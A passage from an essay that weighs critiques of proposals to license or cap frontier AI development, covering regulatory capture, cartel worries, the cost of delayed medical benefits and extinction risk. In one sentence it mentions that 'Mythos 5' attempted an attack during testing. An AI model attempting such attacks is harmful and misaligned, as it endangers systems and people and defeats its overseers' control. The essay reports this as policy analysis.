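Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous models from smaller developers. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software proposed nerve agents, spent far less than $1 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, although its total research spending was much higher. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for a world where many developers have dangerous abilities.

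Their approach also requires more classification than it seems to. Their sample definition covers research aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so an official would still have to judge what kind of system a company was trying to build. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from publishing information to the site licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face. At the strict end, the regulator would still have to draw a line between what the company may and may not build.

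Company-based regulation is a good way to decide who needs a licence and to cover security and internal use. It is less suited to a treaty, because a government could hide a laboratory's spending in its military budget more easily than it could hide 100,000 chips.

### A few companies setting the rules

Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. In September 2026 he responded to Amodei's plan in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, calling the proposed coordination between leading labs a cartel. Huamani and Chan of the Associated Press reported his warning that a handful of labs in one country would agree on both the standards and the speed limit.

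His main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised three firms whose ratings counted under its capital rules, but published no criteria for recognising others. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, because mergers had eliminated the few it had added. Issuers paid these firms to rate their securities, and the firms gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Outside evaluators of AI could end up in the same position if developers choose and pay them and newcomers can't find out how to qualify.

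Other critics also suspect that limits justified by safety would benefit the leading AI companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers seriously but fears that a few private companies will decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research is permissible. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and get protection from China. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow down, using the companies' own public statements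 as evidence.

Licensing can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. If the evidence for a licence costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the application, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Open-weight developers also could never meet a licence condition that requires them to monitor users or withdraw a model. However, not all big companies want this outcome. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reported in July that most of the largest AI companies, but not Anthropic, had signed a letter by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in support of open-weight models.

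Unlike a licence, a cap restrains the leaders first, so smaller companies can catch up to the limit and then compete on price. But MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep running models that already exceed its limit, while forbidding anyone to train new ones. A company that owned a closed model above the limit could then sell it for years without a new rival. Supporters of a cap need an answer to this, such as requiring the owners to offer access on equal terms.

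Defenders of licensing reply that the design of the regulator can limit capture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An analysis in Lawfare describes how such a body could bind every frontier developer under the supervision of a government agency, with appeals to that agency and then to a federal court. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards. These changes would address much of Gomez's objection to competitors making rules in private, but they would do less for open-weight developers.

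It also isn't clear that power would be less concentrated without a licensing law. The White House has already held back frontier models without publishing criteria, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes "critical business decisions guided entirely by vibes". A small company would probably find published criteria easier to satisfy than an official's unexplained preferences.

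The cartel may never form. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. This should reassure Gomez, but it also suggests that a voluntary slowdown won't last.

### Losing the lead and the benefits

Many opponents of a cap fear that a rival would use the time to overtake. Amodei answers that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compares pacing to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because a country with fewer missiles than its rival could still retaliate, whereas a country a few months behind in self-improving AI might fall further behind every month. The more someone believes in runaway self-improvement, the more dangerous both racing and losing the race will seem. The fear of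 being overtaken is therefore a strong objection to one side slowing down alone, but not to a limit that both sides keep and can check.

Even if every country complied with a cap, people would still lose the benefits of new frontier models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Cancer alone kills nearly 10 million people a year. If new models led to treatments that prevented half of those deaths, about 5 million more people would die for each year the treatments were delayed.

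A two-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths, or about one in 800 of the 8 billion people alive today. By this count, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.125 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to lower it by more than about 1.25 points. The calculation leaves out other diseases, which would raise both thresholds, and future generations, which would lower them.

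Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about a technology this useful. The first point is right if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10%. I'm less sure of the second, because a temporary problem can produce a very durable rule. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force in early 2025, long after engineers had found ways to make the sonic boom quieter. More people would push to lift a ban on AI, though, because AI is far more useful.

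The size of the loss also depends on how many of the benefits need new models. A cap that left existing models in use would preserve a lot:

| Benefit | What would happen under such a cap |
|---|---|
| Tutoring, programming and office work | Continues, and grows as more people learn to use it |
| Narrow medical tools, such as tumour detection | Continues, provided the rules exempt training for new versions |
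| New medicines | Existing models still help, but some discoveries come later or not at all |
| Mathematics | Continues for problems that today's models can solve |
| Finding flaws in software | Continues, but defenders lose the help of stronger models |

Progress in medicine depends heavily on bottlenecks other than AI capability. Suppose existing AI can help find a drug in two years and a better model could do it in one. If trials and approval take another seven and a half years, patients wait 9.5 years under the cap and 8.5 years without it. Halving the time for trials and approval would save them almost four years, and a cap wouldn't prevent this change. Kapoor and colleagues similarly want to ask how drug testing could become faster. For a disease that existing models can't help with at all, though, the cap might delay treatment by decades.

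What a cap would prevent also depends on when it is set. A cap at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented the mathematical breakthroughs that OpenAI's later models produced. A cap today would keep those results but prevent future advances that nobody can list yet.

Dean Ball adds an objection about safety. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argues that developers learn what good safeguards look like only from large-scale use, and that AI's economic and defensive benefits require broad distribution. Anthropic's experience with Fable supports him, since the company removed most of the model's biology blocks two months after release. But developers could keep learning from existing models under a cap. The Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5's attempted attack also both happened in tests, too early for experience with customers to have prevented them.

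### No licence for the most dangerous systems

Other critics think that offering licenses for superintelligence concedes too much. In *The Problem*, first published by MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". If they are right, no applicant could qualify, and any approval would be a mistake. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. He heads ControlAI, whose plan licenses less capable systems, so he does not object to licensing in general.

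Even a careful regulator would eventually make a mistake. If it had a 2% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous application, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 35 such applications would be slightly above 50%. The regulator would have to reject every dangerous application, including those that applicants revise and resubmit.

The regulator would be under pressure as well. The applicant would have spent billions of dollars on the model, and its investors, customers and government might all want it approved. Drug regulation offers some evidence that pressure affects regulators' decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that medicines the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some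 of it but stood by their conclusion.

Critics raise similar objections to milder laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think Amodei's proposed legislation would still allow dangerous progress, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A weak federal licence can leave people less protected if it replaces stronger rules.

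In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, until researchers know much more about alignment and regulation. He opposes a permanent ban by one country. A ban is also vulnerable to pressure, because a later legislature can repeal it.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Bensinger and colleagues base their prediction on current methods, so a real advance in understanding could change it. The two sides would then disagree about who decides that the advance has happened. If an agency could decide, every applicant would pressure it. If lifting the ban took a new law or treaty, companies would have to persuade many more people, in public. The harder procedure seems better when nobody could reverse a mistake.

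### The facts in dispute

These critics differ partly in their values, but much of the argument depends on how near dangerous systems are. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a catastrophic botnet extends to September 2027. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their case against limits will weaken considerably if AI agents start to write research papers that expert reviewers accept. If agents keep failing to do so while their benchmark scores rise, governments will have more time than Amodei fears.

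People also disagree about how much of AI's benefit depends on new frontier models. Researchers could study this by giving hospitals, schools and laboratories successive models and measuring how much their results improve each time. If most of the gain came from learning to use one model well, a cap would forgo much less benefit than its opponents expect. But the study would miss discoveries that only a much stronger model could make.

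The evidence on cyber defences is mixed. Gomez, who opposes the leading labs' plan, warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to be especially useful to defenders, which would make a cap on those models partly self-defeating. Governments could measure how long hospitals, banks and utilities take to fix a flaw after an AI model finds it, and compare that with how long a publicly available model takes to exploit it.
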